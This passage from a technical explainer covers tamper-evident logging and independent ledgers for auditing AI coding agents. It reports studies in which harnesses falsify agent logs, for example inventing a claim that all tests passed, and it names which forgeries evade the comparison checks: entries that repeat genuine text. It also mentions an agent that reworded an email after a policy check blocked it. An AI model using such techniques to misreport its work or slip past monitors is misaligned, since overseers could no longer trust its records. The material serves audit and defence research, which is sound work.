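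With a single total, an auditor must process the whole log to check one entry, and a failed check does not identify the entry that changed. If the logger keeps the separate MACs to solve this, an intruder may be able to use them to calculate a valid total for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik mention an extended version of their method that prevents this.

### Finding one entry in a Merkle tree

Hash chains are also slow to check. An auditor who trusts only the chain's final fingerprint has to process every later entry to confirm that an early one belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that the proof for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million would contain 40 million hashes on average. With their design, the history tree, the proof took about 3 kilobytes.

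The history tree is a Merkle tree that can grow. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                        R8
              /                   \
          m1-4                     m5-8
         /    \                   /    \
     m1-2      m3-4           m5-6      m7-8
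     /  \      /  \           /  \      /  \
    m1  m2    m3  m4         m5  m6    m7  m8
    |   |     |   |          |   |     |   |
    e1  e2    e3  e4         e5  e6    e7  e8
```

Changing any entry changes every fingerprint on the path from that entry up to the root. Suppose an auditor trusts R8 and wants to confirm that e2, the entry for build.py, is in the log. The logger supplies the entry and an inclusion proof of three fingerprints, m1, m3-4 and m5-8. The auditor then makes four calculations:

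```
m2    = H(e2)
m1-2  = H(m1   || m2)
m1-4  = H(m1-2 || m3-4)
R8    = H(m1-4 || m5-8)
```

If the last result equals the trusted root, e2 is the second entry in that log. A forger could prove a different entry only by finding other inputs that lead to the same root, which a sound hash function makes impractical. The proof also doesn't reveal the text of the other seven entries, which matters if they concern other customers.

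Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of 16 entries needs four, and a log of a million needs about 20, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. With SHA-256, 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes.

A Merkle tree's encoding can also be ambiguous. Crosby and Wallach prefix each entry with a 0 and each pair of fingerprints with a 1 before hashing, so that nobody can present a pair as an entry. They mark empty places with a special symbol, whereas Bindschaedler and colleagues fill them by repeating the last entry's fingerprint. With that repetition, three entries produce the same root as four entries in which the last two are identical, so a reader has to check the sequence numbers inside the entries to tell the two cases apart.

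### Comparing two versions of the log

An inclusion proof applies to only one root, so the log's owner could change entry 2, rebuild the tree and give out valid inclusion proofs for the new root. An auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the auditor saved the root R6 when the log had six entries, and now receives R8. The logger sends m1-4, m5-6 and m7-8, and the auditor calculates both roots from them:

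```
R6 = H(m1-4 || H(m5-6 || empty))
R8 = H(m1-4 || H(m5-6 || m7-8))
```

If both results match, both trees contain the same m1-4 and m5-6, so the first six entries have not changed. If the owner had altered entry 2 after the auditor saved R6, the old and new trees would have different values for m1-4, and no single value could produce both roots. A proof needs a little more data when the old log ended in the middle of a pair. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof needs five fingerprints.

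A consistency proof also exposes truncation if the auditor has a root from before the cut. If the auditor holds R8 and the owner presents a log of only six entries, the auditor can tell that entries are missing. This check cannot detect the removal of entries added after the last saved root.

Crosby and Wallach emphasize that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody checks it. If the owner knows that nobody will ever examine a particular root, the owner can alter the entries under it without being caught. The auditor doesn't have to check every root, as long as the owner cannot predict which ones the auditor will check. If the auditor checks a random tenth of the roots and the owner tampers with 50 of them, the chance that the auditor misses all 50 is about 0.5%.

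Their tree can also prove that a list of search results is complete. The logger marks certain entries, such as shell commands, and every point above them in the tree, and it includes these marks in the data it hashes. When an auditor asks for all shell commands, the logger returns those entries and a fingerprint for each branch it left out, which lets the auditor confirm that none of the omitted branches is marked. The owner can use the same method to delete old, unmarked entries and prove that no marked ones were deleted. The proof covers only entries in the log and depends on the marks being correct.

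On one processor core, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second from a log of 80 million. Without signing each new root, it added 10,500 a second, so signing took about five-sixths of the time. They also reported more than 8,000 audits a second in their conference slides.

These speeds are more than enough for tool calls. Even at the slower rate, an agent that produces 10,000 records a day, the figure in Sharif's storage estimate, would need less than six seconds of daily processing. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, which combines a hash chain with Merkle trees for batches of entries, added a median of 48 microseconds to each event. It detected all the edits, deletions and changes of order in their tests and raised no false alarms.

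### Signing system calls in the kernel

Speed matters much more when logging system calls, because a busy machine can make them far faster than an agent makes tool calls. For build.py, the records would include the calls that opened customers.csv and connected to the outside server. Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a tamper-evident logger for system calls that runs in the kernel with eBPF.

Nitro is designed to protect logs from an intruder who starts with limited rights and then gains full control. The system calls used in the attack appear in the log, but many loggers queue entries and process them later. In that short interval, the intruder may gain control and change the queue. Nitro calculates each entry's MAC immediately, inside the kernel, and then replaces the key right away, so the key that protected the evidence is gone by the time the intruder takes over.

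Like Ma and Tsudik, Zhao and colleagues combine the MACs into a running total instead of using a hash chain or a Merkle tree. From time to time, Nitro saves a copy of the total in the log, encrypted with a value that it uses once and then erases. An auditor with the starting key can recalculate these copies. The entries up to the last matching copy are intact, so the auditor learns roughly where the tampering began.

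The encryption is there to prevent truncation. An older system, KennyLoggings, stores its totals unencrypted, so an intruder can delete the latest entries and restore an earlier total that matches the shortened log. QuickLog2, another older system, avoids this attack by storing no intermediate totals, but without them an auditor who finds a mismatch cannot tell which entries changed.

Much of Nitro's speed comes from giving each processor core its own key and total, so cores don't have to wait for one another. On a 36-core machine, these secrets used about 1.2 kilobytes of memory, compared with 3.2 megabytes for KennyLoggings. Nitro's log entries are also compact, averaging 24 bytes in a mail server simulation, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit program.

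The researchers measured how much extra processor time each logger used. They report a 10- to 25-fold improvement over existing systems in stress tests and a 2- to 10-fold improvement with ordinary software such as Firefox and the web server Nginx. They also measured how much log data each system lost under the heaviest load, averaged over 30 runs. In addition, they built a version of eAudit, a fast eBPF logger with no tamper evidence, that uses Nitro's cryptography.

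| Log data lost | Simulated mail server | Repeated reads and writes | Compiling the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.9% | 98.0% | 30.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography | 35.7% | 52.1% | 9.8% |
| eAudit | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Nitro | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Adding the same cryptography to eAudit made its losses far worse, so Nitro's advantage must come largely from how it divides the signing among cores and schedules its transfers to disk. The tests come from earlier work on eAudit and create a very heavy load, which an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would rarely match.

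Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro's detection by replaying two attacks 20 times each. In one, they imitated truncation by keeping only a random number of the 25 system calls that an exploit produced. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered entries. In these tests, it saved an encrypted total after every entry. It saves totals less often in normal use, so an auditor would usually locate a change less precisely.

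Nitro's design may also make lost data look like tampering. Nitro adds each entry to the running total before placing it in a buffer. If the buffer then overflows and loses an entry, the auditor's total should no longer match Nitro's, just as if an intruder had deleted the entry. An auditor would have to rule out an overload before concluding that someone altered the log.

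## Who must hold the proof if the log's owner is not trusted?

Somebody other than the log's owner has to hold an earlier fingerprint of the log to expose a rewrite. An outside copy also helps against an owner who keeps two versions of the log from the start.

### Two valid logs for two readers

The company that ran build.py could keep two versions of the four-entry log. One has the true second entry, `python build.py`, and ends in the fingerprint 7b32. The other has `python test.py` instead and ends in 5d10. The company could show the first to its insurer, to support a claim for the leak, and the second to the customer whose data leaked. Every link in both chains would be correct, and if the company signed both versions, both signatures would be valid. Neither the insurer nor the customer could find anything wrong by checking only the version they were shown.

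This is called equivocation, which Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues define in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* as giving readers inconsistent proofs about the entry at a given position in a log. The insurer and the customer would discover it if they compared final fingerprints, but they may not know of each other, and the company has no reason to introduce them.

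Checkpoints let readers make this comparison without meeting. A checkpoint is a short signed statement of the log's state at one moment. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, an Internet-Draft, gives the minimum contents as the chain's identity, the number of records and the latest fingerprint. For the true build.py log, it might look like this:

```
log       coding-agent.example/actions
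entries   4
head      7b32
signature (made with the company's private key)
```

The company anchors the checkpoint by placing it with a party or system whose copy the company cannot change. If the customer later gets that copy, the log ending in 5d10 will not match it. The customer can also use the number of entries to detect a log that somebody has cut short.

### The interval between checkpoints

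Anchoring protects an entry only once a checkpoint covers it. Suppose the company anchors its log every hour and the agent runs build.py at 15:42. Anyone who controls the log has 18 minutes to rewrite the entry, because the 16:00 checkpoint will lock in whichever version exists by then. Anchoring every minute would reduce the time for rewriting to less than a minute.

An owner can lengthen the interval between checkpoints by sending one late and blaming a network fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly, but someone must agree to do this.

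### Signed digests in AWS CloudTrail

CloudTrail records calls to the cloud services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), such as an agent's request to delete a hosted database. It delivers the log files to storage that belongs to the account's owner, so the owner can edit or delete them. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains how a reader can detect such edits and deletions. CloudTrail calculates a fingerprint of each log file. Every hour, it delivers a digest file that lists the latest log files and their fingerprints, and it signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds. Each digest includes the previous digest's signature, so the digests form a chain.

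The account's owner cannot produce a digest for an altered file, because only AWS can sign one. CloudTrail sends a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a missing digest is suspicious. But AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* warns that a badly configured storage bucket or a service disruption can also delay or prevent delivery.

Anyone with the files and AWS's public key can check them, but an auditor who works offline also needs to save the newest digest's signature. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, that signature is in the stored object's metadata, not in the digest itself, so an auditor who copies only the files cannot verify the newest digest.

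CloudTrail is cheap. Tutorials Dojo, a training site, reports that AWS delivers the first copy of management events in each region free, though the owner pays for storage. AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* states that validation is on by default for new trails created in the console.

The owner can turn validation off, though. In AWS's example, an owner disables it at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January. The log files from those eight days never get a digest. A reader can see the break in the chain but cannot check the files delivered during it.

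Readers also have to trust AWS, which could sign a false digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for disputes in which AWS is a party. CloudTrail wouldn't cover the harness's log of build.py. The company could sign hourly digests of that log itself, but because it would hold the signing key, it could sign two versions.

### A timestamping authority

A timestamping authority certifies that data existed by a certain time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure. The company sends the authority the fingerprint of a checkpoint. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result, and returns it as a token. The company checks that the token contains the right fingerprint and stores the token with the checkpoint. Anyone with the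 checkpoint, the token and the authority's certificate can later verify that the checkpoint existed by that time.

The authority never receives the log. The standard also forbids it to examine the fingerprint, except to check its length, or to name the requester in the token. These rules protect privacy, but they make timestamps a weak defence against equivocation. The company could obtain tokens for both versions of the build.py log on the same afternoon, then show one version to the insurer and the other to the customer, each with a genuine token.

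A timestamp exposes a company that starts rewriting the log only after the leak becomes public, because the new version's token will have a later date. The customer is better protected if it requires the company to send every token and checkpoint promptly, because the company then has to commit to one version before it knows what the dispute will be about.

A token shows only the latest date on which the entries could have been created. If the company invents a month of entries and timestamps them tonight, the token correctly shows that they existed by tonight. A reader also has to trust the authority's clock and its protection of the signing key, since anyone who stole the key could issue backdated tokens.

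### Certificate Transparency and outside witnesses

A transparency log is a log that outsiders can read and check as it grows. The largest such system, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Work on it began in 2011, after an intruder compromised the certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates.

A certificate authority now submits each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, and the authority puts these promises in the certificate. The major browsers reject certificates without them. Other organisations, called monitors, download the new entries and use consistency proofs to check that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. Website owners can then find certificates they never requested.

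Even this system does not check for equivocation. Kong, James and colleagues (2026) point out in *CTng* that a dishonest log could show the monitors one tree and a victim's browser another. Researchers have proposed "gossip" protocols to compare what different readers received, but nobody has standardized or deployed them. Browsers reduce the risk by requiring promises from more than one log, typically two, though a dishonest certificate authority can choose which of the approved logs to use.

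Kong and colleagues propose that monitors compare the logs' data among themselves and jointly sign the result. Their basic prototype supported 32 monitors and could tolerate eight faulty ones. The scheme requires most monitors to be honest, so readers would still have to trust the monitors as a group.

Other transparency logs use witnesses, independent services that store the last checkpoint they received from each log. The log sends a witness each new checkpoint with a consistency proof. If the new version extends the old one, the witness adds its signature and the time. It will not sign a version that conflicts with one it has already signed.

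Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if four of five known witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, the owner would need eight signatures from five witnesses, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. But readers would reject every new checkpoint whenever two witnesses were offline.

Witnesses are still fairly new. On transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team warns users not to rely on its development witnesses, which it may reset or withdraw without notice. Sigstore, a project for signing software, announced in *Rekor v2* that it had built witnessing into a new version of its public log. It has since decided to keep the old version as the default on its public service, partly because the new one would require changes to users' software.

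A log can also fail even if its operator is honest. IPng Networks retired one of its certificate logs in September 2025 after a software bug wrote incorrect data to two entries in the tree. An operator cannot quietly correct such an error, because the correction would look like tampering. Feisty Duck, which publishes a security newsletter, reports that only five organisations run the logs that hold most certificates. A company that wants its checkpoints to last for years should therefore use more than one log.

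### SCITT, a general version for other records

Certificate logs accept only certificates, so a company can't use them to anchor an agent's log. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues describes a more general system, which the IETF calls Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Its examples concern software supply chains, but the design also works for other signed statements.

The company signs a statement, which can contain just the fingerprint of a checkpoint, and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the statement is in the log, and the customer can verify it offline with the service's public key.

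Birkholz and colleagues require the service to keep a single, unforked log but let the operator choose how. Before relying on a receipt, a reader should therefore check whether the service has outside witnesses or auditors. A company can register the same statement with several services, so readers don't all have to trust the same one.

A company can also register some statements and hold back others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft. Companies would then have to re-register any statements registered after that point, and those statements would have later registration times.

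The IETF published the architecture as a proposed standard in June 2026. In late November, the *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the standard programming interface as in final editing. The IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related drafts, more than a dozen of them about AI agents, but the working group had not adopted any of these. A company that builds on one of these drafts now may have to change its format later.

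### A public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independently run computers copy and extend under shared rules, which makes it very hard for any one of them to remove an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, Agent Flight Recorder, uses one to hold its checkpoints:

1. The recorder adds each event to a hash chain.
2. After a set number of events, such as 100, it calculates the root of a Merkle tree for that batch.
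3. It hashes the new root together with the previous batch's result, so the batches also form a chain.
4. It sends the 32-byte result to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the batch number, the sender's address and the time.

If M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, the result for that batch is:

```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

To check an event, a reader needs its record, its Merkle proof and access to the blockchain. If the company submits two different results for the same batch from the same address, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

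The reader also has to know which address belongs to the company. Otherwise, the company could anchor two logs from two addresses and give each reader a different address. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose listing each recorder's address and contract elsewhere, for example in a signed document. That document needs to be public before a dispute begins, and every reader needs to see the same one.

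To estimate the cost, the researchers made 100 transactions on a test network and measured how much computation each required. They then calculated the fees for 100,000 events under assumed prices, on Ethereum and on a "layer 2", a cheaper blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The interval is based on an assumed rate of one event per second.

| Events per batch | Interval | Ethereum | Low-cost chain |
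|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Real fees will vary, but most companies could probably afford the low-cost chain. The intervals may be longer in practice. An agent that produces 10,000 records a day would take over 14 minutes on average to fill a batch of 100, and the four-entry build.py log would not fill one. A company should also anchor after a fixed time, even if the batch is not full.

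If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the unprotected interval grows. Many low-cost chains depend on a single operator to put transactions in order, but companies can usually bypass a failed or hostile operator by submitting transactions directly through Ethereum.

### How Agent Flight Recorder performed

The researchers tested five configurations, each adding one feature to the one before. They measured speed over 30 runs of 10,000 synthetic events, such as shell commands, file edits and approvals. To test detection, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two.

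| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured fields, binary format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle batches added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 100% | 100% | 0% |
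| Anchoring added | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system took about 48 microseconds per event in total, about 27 more than the 20 that plain logging took, although the paper describes all 48 as added time. The hash chain alone added about 42 microseconds compared with the faster binary format. Both increases are tiny compared with the time a tool call takes. Roughly one event in a hundred took much longer because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a transaction, which a production system could do in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log.

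The evaluation also included replays of five recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. The plain log took 2.4 microseconds, and the full system added about 14. The runs contained only 38 events and no approvals or handoffs between agents, so they support the speed results for simple coding work but little else.

With a hash chain alone, the checker found edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed changes to the last event because no later event could reveal them. With the Merkle tree, it caught those changes too, because the recorder had already stored each event's fingerprint when it closed the batch.

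These results apply to fairly clumsy tampering. A careful owner would recalculate the later fingerprints after each edit, which the researchers did not do. The Merkle result also depends on the reader still having the original fingerprints.

To test fork detection, the researchers anchored one version of the log, recorded a second version separately, and compared the second with the anchored results. They detected the fork in all ten cases, which follows almost directly from the design because different events give different fingerprints. The test confirms that the software works, but it doesn't cover an owner who anchors both versions from different addresses.

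The researchers also planted failures in synthetic logs and measured how easily an investigator could find them. In a log with a prompt injection, a text search for safety checks returned 79 events, and a search for the handoff that led to the harmful action returned 13. Only one event in each set was relevant. Searches on the structured fields returned only the relevant events. In another log, a text search for "staging" returned one relevant event and one irrelevant one, while a search on the environment field returned only the relevant event.

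The improvement came from the structured fields, not the cryptography, and appeared as soon as the researchers added those fields. They also wrote the queries themselves and compared them with plain-text searches, so an existing tool with searchable fields might work just as well.

### When is a blockchain worth using?

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that only the blockchain configuration lets a neutral outsider verify the log without an intermediary the parties agreed on beforehand. But they tested no other kind of anchor. Their comparison of the alternatives is a theoretical one:

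| Anchor | Whom or what the reader trusts | Who can verify | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The signing key | Holders of the public key | Negligible |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Holders of its certificate | Low |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Holders of a proof | Low |
| Blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Anyone with a proof | Medium |

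The third column makes the options look more different than they are. Public keys and certificates are not secret, so with any of these anchors, almost anyone who has a log entry and its proof can verify the entry. The options differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust. The table also rates a transparency log without outside witnesses, and adding them would reduce the reader's dependence on the operator.

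The researchers recommend blockchains only for some cases. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. They also accept that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have already agreed on an auditor.

In the build.py case, the company's contract with its customer could require it to email every checkpoint to the customer. This would cost almost nothing and give the customer the company's signature on one version of the log. If the customer might later need to convince a court that the emails are genuine and were sent on time, the contract could also name a timestamping authority.

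A person listed in customers.csv may have no contract with the company and no chance to agree on anything in advance. A public anchor would help this person if the company had been using one before the leak. A transparency log with several independent witnesses could work, but the person would have to accept those witnesses as neutral. The best argument for a blockchain is that it removes the need to agree on witnesses. A blockchain could also suit two companies whose agents deal with each other before they have negotiated a contract.

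### What an anchor cannot supply

A fingerprint can confirm a log's contents but cannot replace them. If the company loses the build.py log or refuses to hand it over, the customer can prove that a log existed but not what it contained. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the parties need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing the entries. Their recorder can also encrypt the contents, so the reader may also need a key.

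A checkpoint preserves a false approval as reliably as a real one, so anchoring doesn't make an entry true. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues say their receipts prove only that the issuer made a statement.

Anchoring also does not make a log complete. With Agent Flight Recorder, a reader could detect that a whole batch was missing. But if somebody switched the recorder off at 15:41 and back on at 15:43, the run of build.py at 15:42 would have no entry, and the remaining entries would still match the anchored checkpoint.

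## Can a log that passes every check still be false or incomplete?

Suppose the harness in the build.py case runs `python build.py` but writes `python test.py` in the log. It hashes the false entry, adds it to the chain, signs it and includes it in the next checkpoint, which the company emails to the customer. When the customer checks the log months later, every fingerprint and signature matches, because nobody has changed the entry since the harness wrote it.

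*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a hash chain or signature of this kind a seal. A seal shows that entries have not changed since the harness wrote them. But the harness also determines which entries are written and what they contain, so a seal is no evidence that the log was complete or accurate to begin with. A dishonest company could exploit this to falsify the log, and an ordinary programming error can also leave entries missing or wrong.

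### False logs with valid hash chains

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then altered aider's code so that it falsified the log during the run. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed when rerun. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This result follows from how a hash chain works, but the runs also supplied false logs for later tests.

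Dai and colleagues then looked for better protection in 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log written by that same software, one of them with a checksum, and the other 13 had no such log.

Language models made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one. Four of the 16 projects were nearly dormant, and the audit left out Claude Code because its source code is not public. The result therefore applies to open-source frameworks as released, and a company using one may have added its own protection.

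### The calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

The widely used SWE-agent can leave part of a run out of its log. It accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposal for a log format, that a modern harness "records the run in full".

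Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved log lacked tool calls that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing: 21 because the model had sent several at once, 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two for unknown reasons.

SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused, so only attempts are missing from those gaps, not changes to files. Attempts can still matter to an auditor, as in Nian and colleagues' example of the agent that reworded an email after a policy check had blocked it. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes how a harness may never dispatch a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output to the model. The usual record of the run may not show either problem.

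Of the study's 365 unaltered logs, 33 had such gaps and would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. The problem also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of SWE-agent's 28 logs were misleading, so a company could start losing log entries just by switching from it to another model.

### Can a careful reader notice?

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor could spot a false log by reading it closely. They had five coding agents work on 14 programming tasks, then altered 115 of the resulting logs in one place each. They removed an entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added one. They refined the alterations until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Readers then judged one version at a time.

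| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Unaltered logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet 5's flags were the most reliable. If someone had altered half the logs in a batch, about 90% of the logs it flagged would be altered, compared with 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Sonnet 5 would miss half of the altered logs.

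Newer models may do better at detecting rewritten or invented entries. A missing entry is harder to detect because the log may contain no trace of it. When asked whether aider's logs were faithful, Sonnet 5 rejected seven of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also five of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected more of the faithful logs than of the incomplete ones. Both did much better with the invented paragraph, which reported a test run for which the log contained no output. Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 of those logs and DeepSeek rejected 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

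The models were also overconfident about their evidence. They correctly named the software fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs. They classed 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but the true share was 41% to 69%. Even that share is generous, because it counts tool output that the harness had filed. An auditor who asks a model to review a log therefore shouldn't rely on the model's assessment of how well the evidence supports its answer.

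### Comparing the log with an independent record

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an independent record, which they call a ledger. A harness has to do two things that outside software can observe: it calls a model, and it acts on a machine. The researchers record both and compare the result with the harness's log:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model copies every request and reply.
2. Monitoring software records every process that starts on the agent's machine, its exit code, and every file that changes.
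3. Both programs write to a ledger that the harness does not control. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public timestamping authority certifies its latest fingerprint.
4. Another program copies the harness's log as it grows, which exposes later edits.
5. After the run, a script splits the log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool.
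6. The script looks in the log for every unit of the model traffic in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
7. The script then looks in the ledger for every unit in the log. If one is missing there, the harness invented or changed it.

The proxy also captures the outputs of tools, because the harness sends them to the model in its next request. In the build.py case, the comparison would find two mismatches:

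```
ledger                        harness's log
shell  python build.py        shell  python test.py

from ledger to log:    "python build.py" is missing from the log
from log to ledger:    "python test.py" is missing from the ledger
```

AgentSight also observes agents from outside the harness, but it does not check the harness's log against its observations in both directions.

Some text in a genuine log has no match in the ledger. For example, mini-SWE-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent, adds a message at the end of a run saying that it did not execute the final action, and never sends this message to the model. Each log format therefore needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers define these by an entry's position and structure rather than its wording, which a forger could copy.

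### How well the comparison works

The comparison flagged all 28 of aider's false logs and none of 28 honest ones. The researchers then tested it on logs they had altered after the run, giving it one log at a time, as an auditor would receive them. The last column counts unaltered logs in which the script wrongly reported an invented or changed entry.

| Model and agents | Alterations found | False alarms |
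|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five agents | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three agents | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two agents | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness logs a run's last tool output but doesn't send it to the model, so the proxy never receives it. The researchers had already written an exemption for this in one log format, but they extended it to two more only after reading the logs in this test. The single remaining false alarm therefore understates how often the method would raise one on unfamiliar logs.

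The researchers avoided this problem with GPT-5.5 by fixing every rule and exemption before the first run. The comparison then raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of 3% or 4%. When they compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger from a different task, the script flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lax to detect anything.

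The script reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, and SWE-agent had in fact omitted entries from all 15. Because of its preset thresholds, the script missed four more SWE-agent logs that lacked calls.

The researchers later added the other two agents, cline and opencode, under the same rules. The figure of 52 out of 56 depends on one correction. Their script initially found only three of eight deleted entries in opencode's logs because it could not read the export format. It found all eight once they decoded the export.

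They also tested the method against an attacker by giving DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asking it to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 logs. The comparison caught all 65 entries that contained new text. It missed all 35 that repeated a genuine passage, because it checks only whether the text appears somewhere in the ledger. For example, an agent's true statement that the tests passed could be repeated in the log after a later test had failed. A stricter version, which generally lets each passage in the ledger match only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from cline.

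The method has little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to a typical model call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the log. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two of the agents rewrite their whole log at every step and the prototype kept each version.

### Why the ledger needs both kinds of observation

A harness can also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues altered mini-SWE-agent so that it changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The harness sent the false result to the model through the proxy, so the model traffic recorded in the ledger matched the false log. Checking the test process's exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to conceal, and produced no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

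Process records alone would not be enough either. They do not contain the model's replies, so they would not have revealed the paragraph that aider invented or the calls missing from SWE-agent's logs.

An exit code is also weak evidence, since build.py would return zero with or without the upload. If a harness falsifies the last output of a run, the ledger's only record of that output is the exit code. The comparison missed two alterations in the 66, and in one of them the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final output that the model never received.

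Snapshots of the agent's environment can add detail about what changed. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes them before and after each run in its own test environment, and collects its evidence through channels the agents cannot manipulate. Snapshots would reveal that a file had been deleted, but not that a script had read a file and copied it elsewhere.

The ledger records changed files and new processes, so it would show that build.py started but not that it read customers.csv. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the agent could connect only to the proxy to the model, so build.py's upload would have failed. A company whose agents need wider internet access would have to record their other connections too.

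An auditor also can't use the ledger to confirm who approved an action. When a developer clicks "yes", the click goes to the harness and is neither model traffic nor a new process. The study ran its three consumer products with every confirmation answered in advance, so it did not test false approvals.

### If the company controls the ledger

A customer who distrusts the company's log has little reason to trust a ledger that the company also runs. The public timestamps make it harder to rewrite the ledger later, but the company could change the monitoring software to record false entries from the start. Dai and colleagues assume that the ledger's operator is honest, unless someone else holds a copy.

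The model's provider may hold its own record of the model calls. The researchers retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison gave the same results with either source. A company that falsified its ledger of model calls would risk exposure because it could not edit the provider's copies.

This protection has gaps. The provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode. The copies also contain nothing about processes or files, so they cannot show whether the company falsified an exit code. A customer would also need the company or the provider to hand over the copies.

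*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes another way to get outside evidence of an agent's model calls. The agent's software and an outside notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the model's server, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never learns the contents, but signs a commitment to the exchange. The company can later disclose selected parts, which anyone can check against the notary's signature. This works even if the provider keeps no copy. But the company could make some calls without the notary, so the signatures prove that certain exchanges took place but can't rule out others.

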